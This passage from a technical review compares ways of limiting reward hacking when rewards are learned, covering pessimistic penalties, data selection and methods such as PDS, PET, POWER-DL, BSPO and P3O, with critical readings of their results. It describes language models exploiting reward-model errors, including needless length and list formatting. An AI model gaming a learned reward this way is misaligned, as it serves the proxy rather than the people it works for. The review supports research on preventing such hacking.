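Here $\mu_L$ and $\mu_U$ are the average predicted rewards on the labelled and unlabelled data, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, $k$ is 12.5 and most uncertain labels fall to zero. If the unlabelled data have the higher average, $k$ is zero and the only remaining penalty comes from using the lowest prediction, which for ten networks is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean.

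This rule moves towards zero labels when the labelled data are expert and the rest random, and towards predicted rewards in the reverse case. These were the better choices in Hu and colleagues' own comparison. The rule's weakness is that $\mu_U$ comes from the reward networks, so if they overrate the unlabelled behaviour, $k$ falls when it should rise.

The theoretical version of PDS instead considers every reward function that fits the labels closely enough and picks the one under which the best achievable value is lowest. Penalising each step separately is easier to compute but more cautious, because a single plausible reward function may not give the lowest plausible reward at every step.

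### Why unlabelled data reduce only one source of error

For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features, Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\underbrace{\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_LC_L+N_UC_U}}}_{\text{uncertainty about transitions}}+\underbrace{\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_LC_L}}}_{\text{uncertainty about rewards}} .$$

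$N_L$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps, and $C_L$ and $C_U$ measure how well each set covers the best policy's behaviour. The largest possible reward is $r_{\max}$, $c$ is a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are logarithmic terms.

An unlabelled record shows which state followed an action but gives no information about the reward, so it reduces only the term for uncertainty about transitions. Adding 990,000 unlabelled steps to 10,000 labelled ones with equal coverage cuts that term tenfold, ignoring the logarithmic factor, and leaves the reward term unchanged. With unlimited unlabelled data, only the uncertainty about rewards would remain.

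Lai, Chang and Wu (2024) note that real problems rarely satisfy the linear assumption, and they extend PDS to a broader class of functions in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their bound, like Yu and colleagues', has one term that shrinks with labelled data and another that shrinks with unlabelled data. In both bounds, the second term grows faster with the horizon, so unlabelled data should help most in long tasks.

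### How well PDS performed

On the four Meta-World door and drawer tasks, PDS averaged a return of 119.1, compared with 105.5 for plain reward prediction and 113.0 for true rewards. Nearly all of its lead over plain prediction comes from the drawer-opening task, where the return rose from 102.6 to 153.8. The standard deviation across plain prediction's five runs on that task was 40.2, compared with 0.4 for PDS, so PDS may have helped mainly by preventing a few failed runs. On four sets of AntMaze tasks with several goals, PDS averaged 41.2 and plain prediction averaged 29.0.

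PDS also beat plain prediction on nine of ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets. But it beat training on the true rewards on nine of the ten too, and tied on the other, which better reward estimates can't explain. Lowering the rewards on unlabelled steps also changes which recorded actions IQL imitates most, which may account for part of PDS's success.

Hu and colleagues argue that plain prediction does badly mainly because it overestimates rewards. To test this, they ran extra experiments that varied how plain prediction was trained. The most useful comparison is with the average of ten networks, because it separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of having an ensemble. The table shows normalised scores.

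| Dataset (labelled, unlabelled) | One network | Average of ten | PDS, extra experiments | PDS, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (expert, random) | 2.7 | 18.9 | 77.6 | 39.5 |
| Walker2d (random, expert) | 95.3 | 91.4 | 105.1 | 101.4 |
| Hopper (expert, random) | 27.9 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Hopper (random, expert) | 84.7 | 78.4 | 93.8 | 92.3 |

PDS did better than the average of ten networks on every dataset, so its advantage doesn't come from averaging alone. The size of this advantage is unclear, because PDS's own scores differ so much between these experiments and the main results. On Walker2d with expert labels, for example, one network scored 39.6 after two passes through the data, far below PDS's 77.6 in these experiments but almost equal to its 39.5 in the main results.

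None of these experiments measures overestimation. D4RL contains the true rewards, so Hu and colleagues could have compared the predicted rewards with them, either on the unlabelled steps or along the trained policy's trajectories. Their results are compatible with overestimation as the cause but don't establish it.

### Fine-tuning a reward model to be pessimistic

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of caution is a penalty on the policy. Training maximises

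$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to it. This penalty has the weakness described above, since it measures how far the policy has moved and not whether the reward model is reliable where it has moved to.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution in the reward model instead and drop the KL penalty. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model trained on a fixed set of human comparisons and fine-tunes it to minimise

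$$\mathbb E_{\pi_n}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\hat r]+\lambda\,\mathcal L(\hat r).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the human comparisons, $\lambda$ sets its weight, and $\pi_n$ is best-of-$n$ sampling from the starting model, scored by $\hat r$. At each step, PET finds the responses that the current reward model scores highest and lowers their scores relative to ordinary responses. The loss $\mathcal L$ counteracts this where human comparisons support the high score, but an overrated response with little support loses its advantage.

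Training a policy and a reward model against each other is often unstable, because each has to keep adapting to the other. With best-of-$n$ sampling, only the reward model needs training, because choosing the response that scores highest under $\hat r$ already gives the highest average $\hat r$ of any policy that draws $n$ responses and keeps one.

Xu and colleagues tested PET on summarising online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. They trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, against the ordinary and the pessimistic reward models. A larger language model judged how often each policy's summaries were better than human-written ones.

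| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, while the one trained on PET's reward model did well even though it moved very far from the starting model. This is strong evidence that PET removed most of the exploitable errors. However, its summaries scored barely higher than those from the usual method, at 40.8 per cent against 40.2. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the model that labelled the comparisons also scored the results, so the true reward was known. PET reached 98.3 per cent, against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0 for DPO.

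Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far PET's policy can fall short of any best-of-$n$ policy that the comparisons cover well. The bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. It doesn't extend to the PPO results. PET used $n=64$, and a best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples, whereas the PPO policy reached 114. The experiment therefore shows PET working far outside the conditions of its proof, on two tasks with small models.

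### POWER-DL and labels that fade

Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER-DL addresses the two failures they identified, in which a poor choice looks good by chance (Type I) or a good choice looks poor (Type II). Its first part, POWER, seeks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons. It also adds a weighted entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, in which long responses count for less. This addition lets Rashidinejad and Tian replace the contest between policy and reward with a single objective. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, of lengths $|y^+|$ and $|y^-|$, training maximises the average of

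$$\log S\Big(\beta\Big[\tfrac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|}-\tfrac{\log\pi(y^-)}{|y^-|}+\tfrac{1}{|y^+|}-\tfrac{1}{|y^-|}\Big]\Big)+\eta\beta\,\tfrac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|},$$

where $S(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The first term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The last raises the probability of preferred responses outright, so a response that wins many comparisons gains much more than one that wins once. In their Type I example with $N$ comparisons, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER finds the best available policy if $\eta$ exceeds $(2+e)/(N-2-e)$, which is about 0.05 for 100 comparisons. In their Type II example, POWER alone still falls short by more than 0.2.

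The second part, dynamic labels (DL), deals with Type II. Each pair's label starts at 1 for the recorded winner. After every update, the label moves part of the way towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the model. For a pair that was compared once, this value is the model's current probability that the recorded winner is better. If that probability is 0.3, the label moves from 1 towards 0.3.

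Labels fade at the same rate for common and rare pairs, but the model learns faster from common ones. It therefore learns the recorded preference on a common pair before the label fades, while on a rare pair the label fades first and the model's predictions change little. Pseudo-labelling has the opposite effect.

Rashidinejad and Tian trained 8-billion-parameter language models and measured how often a judge preferred the models' responses to GPT-4-Turbo's. The largest gains over DPO came with about 7,000 comparisons that other models had generated. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 18.5 per cent with DPO to 31.5 per cent with POWER and dynamic labels, and the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 10.0 to 21.5 per cent. POWER without dynamic labels reached 29.6 and 19.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from the pessimistic objective.

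The gains were smaller, between 3 and 7 points, in the three other settings, which used more comparisons or responses from the starting model itself. In those settings, a few competing methods matched or beat POWER-DL on individual measures. The pattern fits the theory, because comparisons from other models are more likely to leave gaps in coverage. POWER-DL maintained or improved accuracy on school mathematics problems, while DPO sometimes lowered it considerably.

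### Minimum values for unsupported responses

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, apply caution to the value estimate. They treat a response as a sequence of actions, each of which adds a token (a word or part of a word). An action is supported if that token could follow the preceding text in the data that trained the reward model. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), computes values with the rule

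$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a') & \text{if } a \text{ is supported,}\\[2pt] r_{\min}/(1-\gamma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An unsupported token gets the lowest possible value, as if every later reward were the minimum, so the policy learns to avoid it. The reward model keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token, which is trained on the same data and used to determine which tokens are supported.

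Dai and colleagues first checked whether the learned reward model was more reliable on supported responses. They collected responses generated during ordinary training and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. The learned reward model picked the better response 75.9 per cent of the time when the responses were supported and 58.1 per cent when they weren't. The share of unsupported responses grew as training continued, which fits Gao and colleagues' explanation of over-optimisation.

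BSPO provably improves steadily until it reaches the best supported policy, and in experiments it prevented over-optimisation better than the methods it was compared with. Unlike a KL penalty, it allows the policy to move far from the starting model as long as the policy stays within the reward model's training data.

BSPO deliberately leaves the values of supported behaviour unchanged, so it also keeps any reward errors there. The learned reward model was wrong on about a quarter of the supported comparisons. Some of these errors were probably in comparisons where the options were nearly equal, but BSPO does not protect against the rest.

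### When there is no single reward scale

Some methods replace the reward model with a preference model $p(y_1,y_2)$, which gives the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$. It can represent preferences that go round in a circle, which no reward function can. Training then looks for a policy that holds its own against any opponent. The natural pessimistic version also assumes the least favourable preferences that fit the data:

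$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\pi'}\,\min_{p}\;p(\pi,\pi').$$

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that pessimism can backfire. Suppose people always prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. If the policy always chooses $y_1$, the opponent can choose $y_3$, and the pessimistic assumption is that $y_1$ then loses every time. Always choosing $y_3$ fails against $y_1$ for the same reason. The best guarantee comes from choosing each half the time, which wins at least 25 per cent of comparisons, so pessimism leads the policy to give half its probability to a response about which nothing is known.

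Gupta and colleagues remedy this by limiting the opponent to responses that the data cover. The policy then chooses $y_1$ every time. They prove that people would prefer the resulting policy to any well-covered alternative with probability at least $\tfrac12-2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$. Here $C$ sets how loosely "well covered" is defined, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that plausible preference models can disagree on the data. With $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the guaranteed minimum is 46 per cent.

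The practical algorithm, P3O, trains the policy against an opponent that averages the policy's own earlier versions. The preference model learns to favour this opponent, subject to a penalty for departing from its original predictions. A variant, PRPO, uses a reward model instead. In tests on summarisation and conversations with an assistant, with another language model as the judge, both algorithms kept improving or held steady, while DPO got worse with long training.

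These experiments also directly measured two well-known forms of reward hacking, needless length and list formatting. In the assistant task, REINFORCE, a standard method without pessimism, produced responses 40 to 50 per cent longer than P3O's and formatted nearly all of them as lists. Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism, produced responses just as long as REINFORCE's but still matched the pessimistic methods' win rates. When the judge had to value brevity as well as helpfulness, P3O and PRPO did much better than Nash-EMA.

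Gupta and colleagues switched off the restriction on the opponent in their language-model experiments because the starting model already resembled the data, so those experiments do not test it. Their direct evidence for the restriction comes from small problems with three responses, where it did best when the rarely sampled response was poor.

### A common form for several penalties

Most of these methods train the policy on a lower estimate of the reward than the best fit to the data. They differ in how they choose it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers several of the choices. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution $p$ instead of a number. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays a price $b$ for each unit of KL divergence between them.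 The resulting reward is

$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb E_Q[r]+b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}=-b\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/b}\big].$$

If the penalty $b$ for changing $p$ is very high, the adversary changes nothing and $\tilde r$ is the mean. If it is close to zero, $\tilde r$ is the lowest reward that $p$ allows. If $p$ is a normal distribution, $\tilde r$ is $\mu-\sigma^2/2b$. These are the three usual ways of combining an ensemble of reward models: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

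Suppose eight of ten models predict a reward of 1 for a response and the other two predict 0. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. At $b=0.5$ the formula gives 0.59, close to the variance rule's 0.64. At $b=0.05$ the formula gives 0.08, but the variance rule gives $-0.8$, which is lower than any of the ten predictions. The variance rule can therefore be much too cautious when the penalty is heavy and the models split into groups with very different predictions. PDS subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, and its floor at zero prevents negative rewards like this one.

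PET and P3O belong to the same family, although the formula doesn't reproduce them exactly. They search for the least favourable model that still fits the human comparisons, whereas an ensemble rule lowers each reward separately. The theoretical version of PDS uses the same kind of search.

These methods depend on knowing how uncertain the reward is. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the models in an ensemble can share errors, as LEASE's did, and add that even the disagreement between models is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 per cent. Training on simple choices adds to the problem, because the label is the same whether a person prefers a response slightly or strongly. Their contribution is a derivation, which they do not test by training policies.

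### What caution costs

A penalty on uncertain rewards lowers accurate estimates as well as inaccurate ones. In the example of the odd manoeuvre, it prevented a loss of 11.6. If the model had been right that the manoeuvre was worth 0.8, the same penalty would have prevented a gain of 17.4. With these figures, trusting the model gives a better average outcome whenever its chance of being right exceeds 40 per cent. Pessimism makes sense if the designer cares more about avoiding a bad outcome than about the average one, or expects optimisation to exploit the model's mistakes.

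Several results in this section show that too much pessimism can hurt performance. Adding a KL penalty to PET's already pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8 to 36.0 per cent. On Walker2d with random labelled data and expert unlabelled data, PDS scored 0.4 at its most cautious setting, which labels the unlabelled data with zero reward, and 101.4 at its automatic setting. In their three-response problems, Gupta and colleagues found that methods without pessimism could do well when the rarely sampled response was good.

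Reducing the KL penalty everywhere is only a partial solution because, as Rashidinejad and Tian point out, it may correct excessive caution on one prompt and allow over-optimisation on another.

### Strict offline training followed by online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that conservative offline training can even increase reward hacking during later online training. They used DPO to train Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on a fixed set of comparisons at three levels of conservatism ($\beta$ = 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379). They then trained each resulting model online on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, rewarding its new answers with the average score of three small reward models. The true reward was the share of correct final answers, which training never used.

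They divided the learned and true rewards each by its starting value and called the difference between the results the Goodhart gap. They measured damage as the area under this gap over training, counting only the times when the gap was positive.

| Offline $\beta$ | Area under the gap | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

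Sahoo and colleagues attribute the increase to stricter training, which concentrates the model's probability on a narrower range of responses. In their account, the reward models disagree more about these responses, and online training exploits the disagreement faster.

Their own measurements give this chain little support. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, was almost identical across the three models after offline training, at 0.81 to 0.82. The strictest model then gained entropy online instead of losing it. A proof in their appendix concludes that entropy rises with $\beta$, the opposite of what the chain requires. The strictest model's answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data than the other models' answers were, which should have made the reward models more reliable.

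The damage measure has problems too. The gap was negative for most of training, which means the true reward had usually grown more than the learned reward, each relative to its starting value. For the least strict model, the gap fell as low as minus 3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant. Since the damage measure counts only the area where the gap is positive, this model's low score may be a poor indication of how much it hacked.

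Three settings are also too few to establish a trend, since three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more values of $\beta$ and other models. They fitted a curve to the three points and derived an ideal $\beta$ of about 1.08, but concede that such a curve fits three points exactly by construction. The penalty during online training also increased with $\beta$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage.

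The study's reward hacking occurred while the models wrote new answers and had them scored. A learner with a fixed dataset can't do this, so the study does not test purely offline learning. The result matters most to a designer who plans to continue training online, because a strict offline stage does not correct the errors in the online reward model.

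## Selection and conservatism compared

Selection removes doubtful records or labels before training, whereas conservatism keeps them and trains more cautiously. A small example shows where the two approaches agree and differ.

### Four transitions

Suppose a learner has to choose one of four recorded actions in the same state, and each action ends the episode. An ensemble of reward models predicts the rewards, and the standard deviation of the predictions measures their uncertainty. One designer removes every transition with a standard deviation above 0.1. Another keeps them all and subtracts one standard deviation from each predicted reward.

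| Action | Learned reward | Deviation | Filter | Penalised reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | keeps | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.40 | removes | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | removes | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.97 | 0.04 | keeps | 0.93 | 0.1 |

Without a defence, the learner chooses B and earns 0.2. With either the filter or the penalty, it rejects B but chooses D and earns 0.1, slightly less than with no defence. If D were not in the data, the learner would choose A and earn 0.9 with either defence.

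D is a confident error: the models agree on it and are all wrong. Making either defence stricter doesn't help. D's deviation is smaller than A's, so a heavier penalty increases D's lead over A, from 0.08 with a penalty of one deviation to 0.17 with a penalty of ten. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.045 removes A and keeps D. A true label for D would solve the problem, but a designer who chooses what to label by uncertainty would label B first.

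The filter removes C from the data, while the penalty only lowers its reward. Suppose C leads to a second state instead of ending the episode, and that state has a single action whose reward of 0.8 the models predict exactly. With $\gamma=0.99$, C is now worth $0.7+0.99\times0.8\approx1.49$, which makes it the best choice. The penalised learner values C at $0.30+0.79=1.09$, more than D's 0.93, and chooses it. The filter has deleted the only record of where C leads, so its learner still chooses D. Even a learner with no defence would choose C here. A filter threshold of 0.35 would have removed B and kept C, but the designer can't know this without the true rewards.

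This drawback applies to filters that delete transitions, such as CDS. The filter in LEASE only removes doubtful preference pairs from the reward model's training, and the policy still learns from every recorded transition. A sharp threshold isn't necessarily a problem. In a test of *OPRIDE*, lowering the discount factor gradually for uncertain records worked about as well as lowering it at a threshold, and both versions kept the records in the data.

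### CDS and PDS on the same mazes

*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* provides the closest head-to-head result for partly labelled data. It compares CDS, which gives unlabelled steps zero reward and keeps those with high estimated values, with PDS, which keeps every step and penalises uncertain predicted rewards. The tests used four versions of the data for a medium-sized AntMaze with three goals. The table gives average normalised scores over five runs, with the spread between runs for the two methods that include a defence.

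| Data | Zero labels | Zero labels, CDS | Predicted rewards | PDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, directed | 15.8 | 40.6 ± 4.0 | 26.2 | 40.0 ± 3.6 |
| Play, undirected | 19.6 | 37.2 ± 5.1 | 27.2 | 29.2 ± 4.1 |
| Diverse, directed | 8.7 | 33.3 ± 11.5 | 20.2 | 53.2 ± 3.6 |
| Diverse, undirected | 9.7 | 40.7 ± 3.5 | 42.2 | 42.5 ± 5.2 |

CDS scores higher in the second row, PDS scores higher in the third, and the other two rows are effectively ties. If the spreads are standard deviations, CDS's lead is about 2.7 standard errors and PDS's is about 3.7. PDS has the higher average, 41.2 to 38.0, but only because of the third row. Without that row, CDS leads 39.5 to 37.2.

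Even the two clear differences don't show which defence is better, because the methods also use different labels. Selection raised the average score with zero labels by 24.5 points from 13.5, and the penalty raised the average score with predicted rewards by 12.3 points from 29.0, so selection had more room to improve the score. In the last row, predicted rewards did as well without a penalty as with one, so there was apparently little reward hacking to prevent.

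The table doesn't include the most important comparison here, CDS with predicted rewards. Without the protection of zero labels, CDS might favour overrated transitions.

The backbone algorithm also affects the results. Hu and colleagues ran zero labelling on IQL, which they also used for PDS. When Yu and colleagues used CQL on a medium maze with three goals, adding CDS to zero labelling raised the score only from 26.5 to 31.5.

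### How much of selection's gain concerns the reward

Selection can help even when every reward is correct. Yu and colleagues also ran CDS with the true rewards on all the data. On Hopper, with labelled expert data and unlabelled medium data, adding all the unlabelled steps with their true rewards lowered CQL's score from 77.1 to 64.6. Using CDS to select among those steps raised it to 82.5.

The next table extends the comparison to all seven Hopper settings. The last two columns show how many points CDS added over using all the unlabelled data, first with true rewards and then with zero labels.

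| Labelled, unlabelled data | True rewards, all steps | True rewards, CDS | Gain with true rewards | Gain with zero labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, random | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 | +2.9 |
| Expert, medium | 64.6 | 82.5 | +17.9 | +13.9 |
| Expert, expert | 112.3 | 106.6 | −5.7 | −2.3 |
| Medium, random | 38.9 | 41.2 | +2.3 | +23.3 |
| Medium, expert | 107.5 | 111.1 | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| Random, medium | 69.8 | 92.3 | +22.5 | +16.4 |
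| Random, expert | 102.8 | 110.9 | +8.1 | +5.3 |

On average, CDS adds 6.6 points with true rewards and 8.8 with zero labels. Selection clearly appears to repair reward error in only one setting, medium labelled data with random unlabelled data. Without that setting, the average gain is 7.3 points with true rewards and 6.4 with zero labels.

CDS also helped more with true rewards than with zero labels in two other settings. On the ten tasks in which an arm used camera images, it raised average success by 8.4 percentage points with true rewards and by 7.7 with zero labels. On the medium maze with three goals, the gains were 13.8 and 5.0 points. On the door and drawer tasks, CDS helped more with zero labels, adding 14.8 points compared with 10.7 with true rewards.

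Selection may work for different reasons in the two cases, even though the gains are similar. But because the gains are similar, a higher score after selection is poor evidence of less reward hacking unless the same selection has also been tried with true rewards. Labelling an unlabelled step with zero reward also never overrates it, so these results don't cover the errors that a policy would exploit.

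### Pessimism on all the data

If much of selection's benefit comes from avoiding harmful data, a better conservative learner might make selection unnecessary. *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that it does. Its method, UTDS, trains five Q-networks on all the data shared between tasks and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the value estimates. It applies a similar penalty to actions the current policy would take but the data may not contain.

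Their theory concerns problems that are linear in known features. If $\Gamma(s,a;\mathcal D)$ is the uncertainty about a pair given the data $\mathcal D$, adding data can only reduce it. The shortfall over $T$ steps therefore satisfies

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_t,a_t;\mathcal D_{\text{all}})\big]\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_t,a_t;\mathcal D_{\text{own}})\big],$$

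where $\mathcal D_{\text{own}}$ is the task's own data and $\mathcal D_{\text{all}}$ also includes the shared data. Irrelevant data may fail to improve this guarantee but can't weaken it, so there is no need to filter them out.

Bai and colleagues tested UTDS on twelve tasks with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and an arm. For each task, they added data from another task with the same body, relabelled with the new task's true reward. On the walker tasks, UTDS generally did better than CDS, especially when the task's own data didn't come from an expert. On the arm tasks, CQL did poorly when trained on all the shared data, whereas UTDS improved in every setting. Whether selection is needed therefore seems to depend on the kind of conservatism as well as on the data.

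Sharing data did not always help UTDS. On the four-legged robot, borrowed data slightly lowered its scores when the task's own data were already good. The networks' disagreement also rose on some of the task's own records after sharing, which cannot happen under the linear theory. Bai and colleagues suggest that the features learned by the networks are too inaccurate for the theory to hold exactly.

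Their comparison with CDS is also imperfect. They had to write their own version of CDS because the original code had not been released. As they describe it, their version always keeps the top tenth of the shared data, whereas the original rule compares each shared transition with the labelled data and can keep much more when the shared data are good. They also ran CDS on CQL, so the methods compared differ in their form of pessimism as well as in how they select data.

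More importantly, these experiments used true rewards, and the argument doesn't apply to predicted rewards. The uncertainty $\Gamma$ shrinks as records are added, even if a reward model labelled all the new ones and made the same mistake on each. Keeping all the data is then safe only if a separate penalty accounts for the uncertainty about rewards.

### Whether selection can replace conservatism

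The published selection methods already rely on conservatism, so they offer little evidence that selection could make it unnecessary. CDS ranks transitions by a conservative learner's values, Liu and colleagues ran LEASE on CQL and IQL, and Zhang and colleagues used a pessimistic reward with every labelling rule in their main experiments. None of these experiments tests selection on a learner without restraints.

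There is also reason to expect that test to go badly. After the filter deletes B in the four-transition example, the Q-function still gives B a value, extrapolated from similar actions. If that value is above 0.97, an ordinary Q-learner chooses B. Deleting a record therefore rules out the action only if the learner avoids actions that are missing from the data. The reward penalty doesn't depend on the learner doing this, because B stays in the data with a reward of 0.60.

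Some evidence suggests that a reward penalty can work without conservative value estimates. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lowers the predicted rewards by a multiple of their standard error, then uses standard fitted Q-iteration, which has no conservative term.

Zhu and colleagues' main application is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to the brain. The device records neural signals every second but measures slowness of movement, which determines the reward, only every two minutes. They built a simulator from one patient's records and generated datasets with 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations. The table gives the average total reward over 200 repetitions. All the totals are negative, and higher is better.

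| Data | No reward penalty | Reward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled observations only | −1198 | −1179 |
| All observations | −1166 | −1124 |

The penalty adds 19 points when the learner uses only labelled observations and 42 when it uses all observations, as expected if the penalty mainly protects against errors in predicted rewards. But the method for using all observations also fits the reward model differently, using the unlabelled data to reduce the model's uncertainty, so the penalty may not account for all 42 points. PDS scored −1142 in the same test. Giving unlabelled observations the lowest reward resulted in a score of −1205, slightly worse than discarding them.

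Their theory gives a reason to expect the penalty to help. With unlimited unlabelled data, the shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt B$ times the reward estimate's average error on the labelled data. For plain prediction, $B$ is the largest ratio $d^\pi(s,a)/d_L(s,a)$ that any policy can reach, where $d_L(s,a)$ is the share of the labelled data made up of the pair $(s,a)$, while with the penalty, $B$ is the largest ratio that the best policy reaches.

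If the labelled data contain every pair at least half as often as the best policy visits it, $B$ is at most 2 with the penalty. Without the penalty, $B$ is at least 1,000 if some other policy can spend half its time on a pair that makes up one in 2,000 labelled records. The square roots of these bounds are about 1.4 and 32. However, the penalty also counts towards the average error of the penalised reward.

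These results require the combined data to cover the behaviour of every possible policy. The brain-stimulation data probably came close to this, because the simulated device chose at random between only two stimulation levels. When coverage is narrower, conservatism about the environment becomes useful again. In another test, Zhu and colleagues found that the reward penalty alone worked better when the unlabelled data were nearly random, but adding a penalty for uncertain transitions worked better when the data stayed close to the best policy's behaviour. A robot's log of mostly competent behaviour is more like the second case.

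### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies selection and conservatism independently while keeping the predicted labels the same. An experiment that did so would use one dataset, one small set of true labels and one ensemble of reward models. It would test all eight combinations of three choices: whether a filter removes doubtful transitions, whether a penalty lowers uncertain rewards, and whether the backbone algorithm is conservative. TD3+BC would suit the last comparison because removing its imitation term leaves an ordinary online algorithm.

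Each combination should also be trained on the true rewards. The filter should remove the same transitions as before, and the penalty should subtract the same amounts, so that only the underlying labels differ. If the filter helps equally with learned and true rewards, the benefit probably comes from removing poor data. Another set of runs should remove the same number of transitions at random, to show whether the choice of transitions matters.

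Both the learned return and the true return should be tracked throughout training. The difference between their gains over the behaviour policy,

$$\big[J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J_{\hat r}(\pi_b)\big]-\big[J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_b)\big],$$

is the error term from the earlier identity. A defence that prevents hacking should reduce this difference and raise the true return. If it raises both returns by the same amount, it has improved the policy without reducing the exploitation of reward errors. The learned return has to come from the original reward model in every run, because a penalised model would make the difference look smaller even if the policy had not changed.

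The choice of data matters as much as the measurements. The experiment should use data on which zero or random rewards clearly fail, such as Choi and colleagues' Meta-World datasets, rather than Hopper-medium. Some runs should also include a planted error like D. To create one, the researchers could withhold every label for one kind of poor behaviour that resembles good behaviour, then check that the models all overrate it. They should choose the thresholds and penalty weights using a few true labels held back from training, not by running policies in a simulator.

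The experiment needs more runs than usual. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. Testing whether two defences together do more than the sum of their separate effects requires comparing four averages, and the standard error of that comparison is $10/\sqrt n$ with $n$ runs for each average. The standard error is 4.5 points with five runs and 2.5 with sixteen, which is enough to detect an effect of about 5 points. With eight combinations and two kinds of reward, sixteen runs each add up to 256 per dataset, not counting the random-removal runs. An experiment of this size is feasible, since Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents for their study of wrong rewards.
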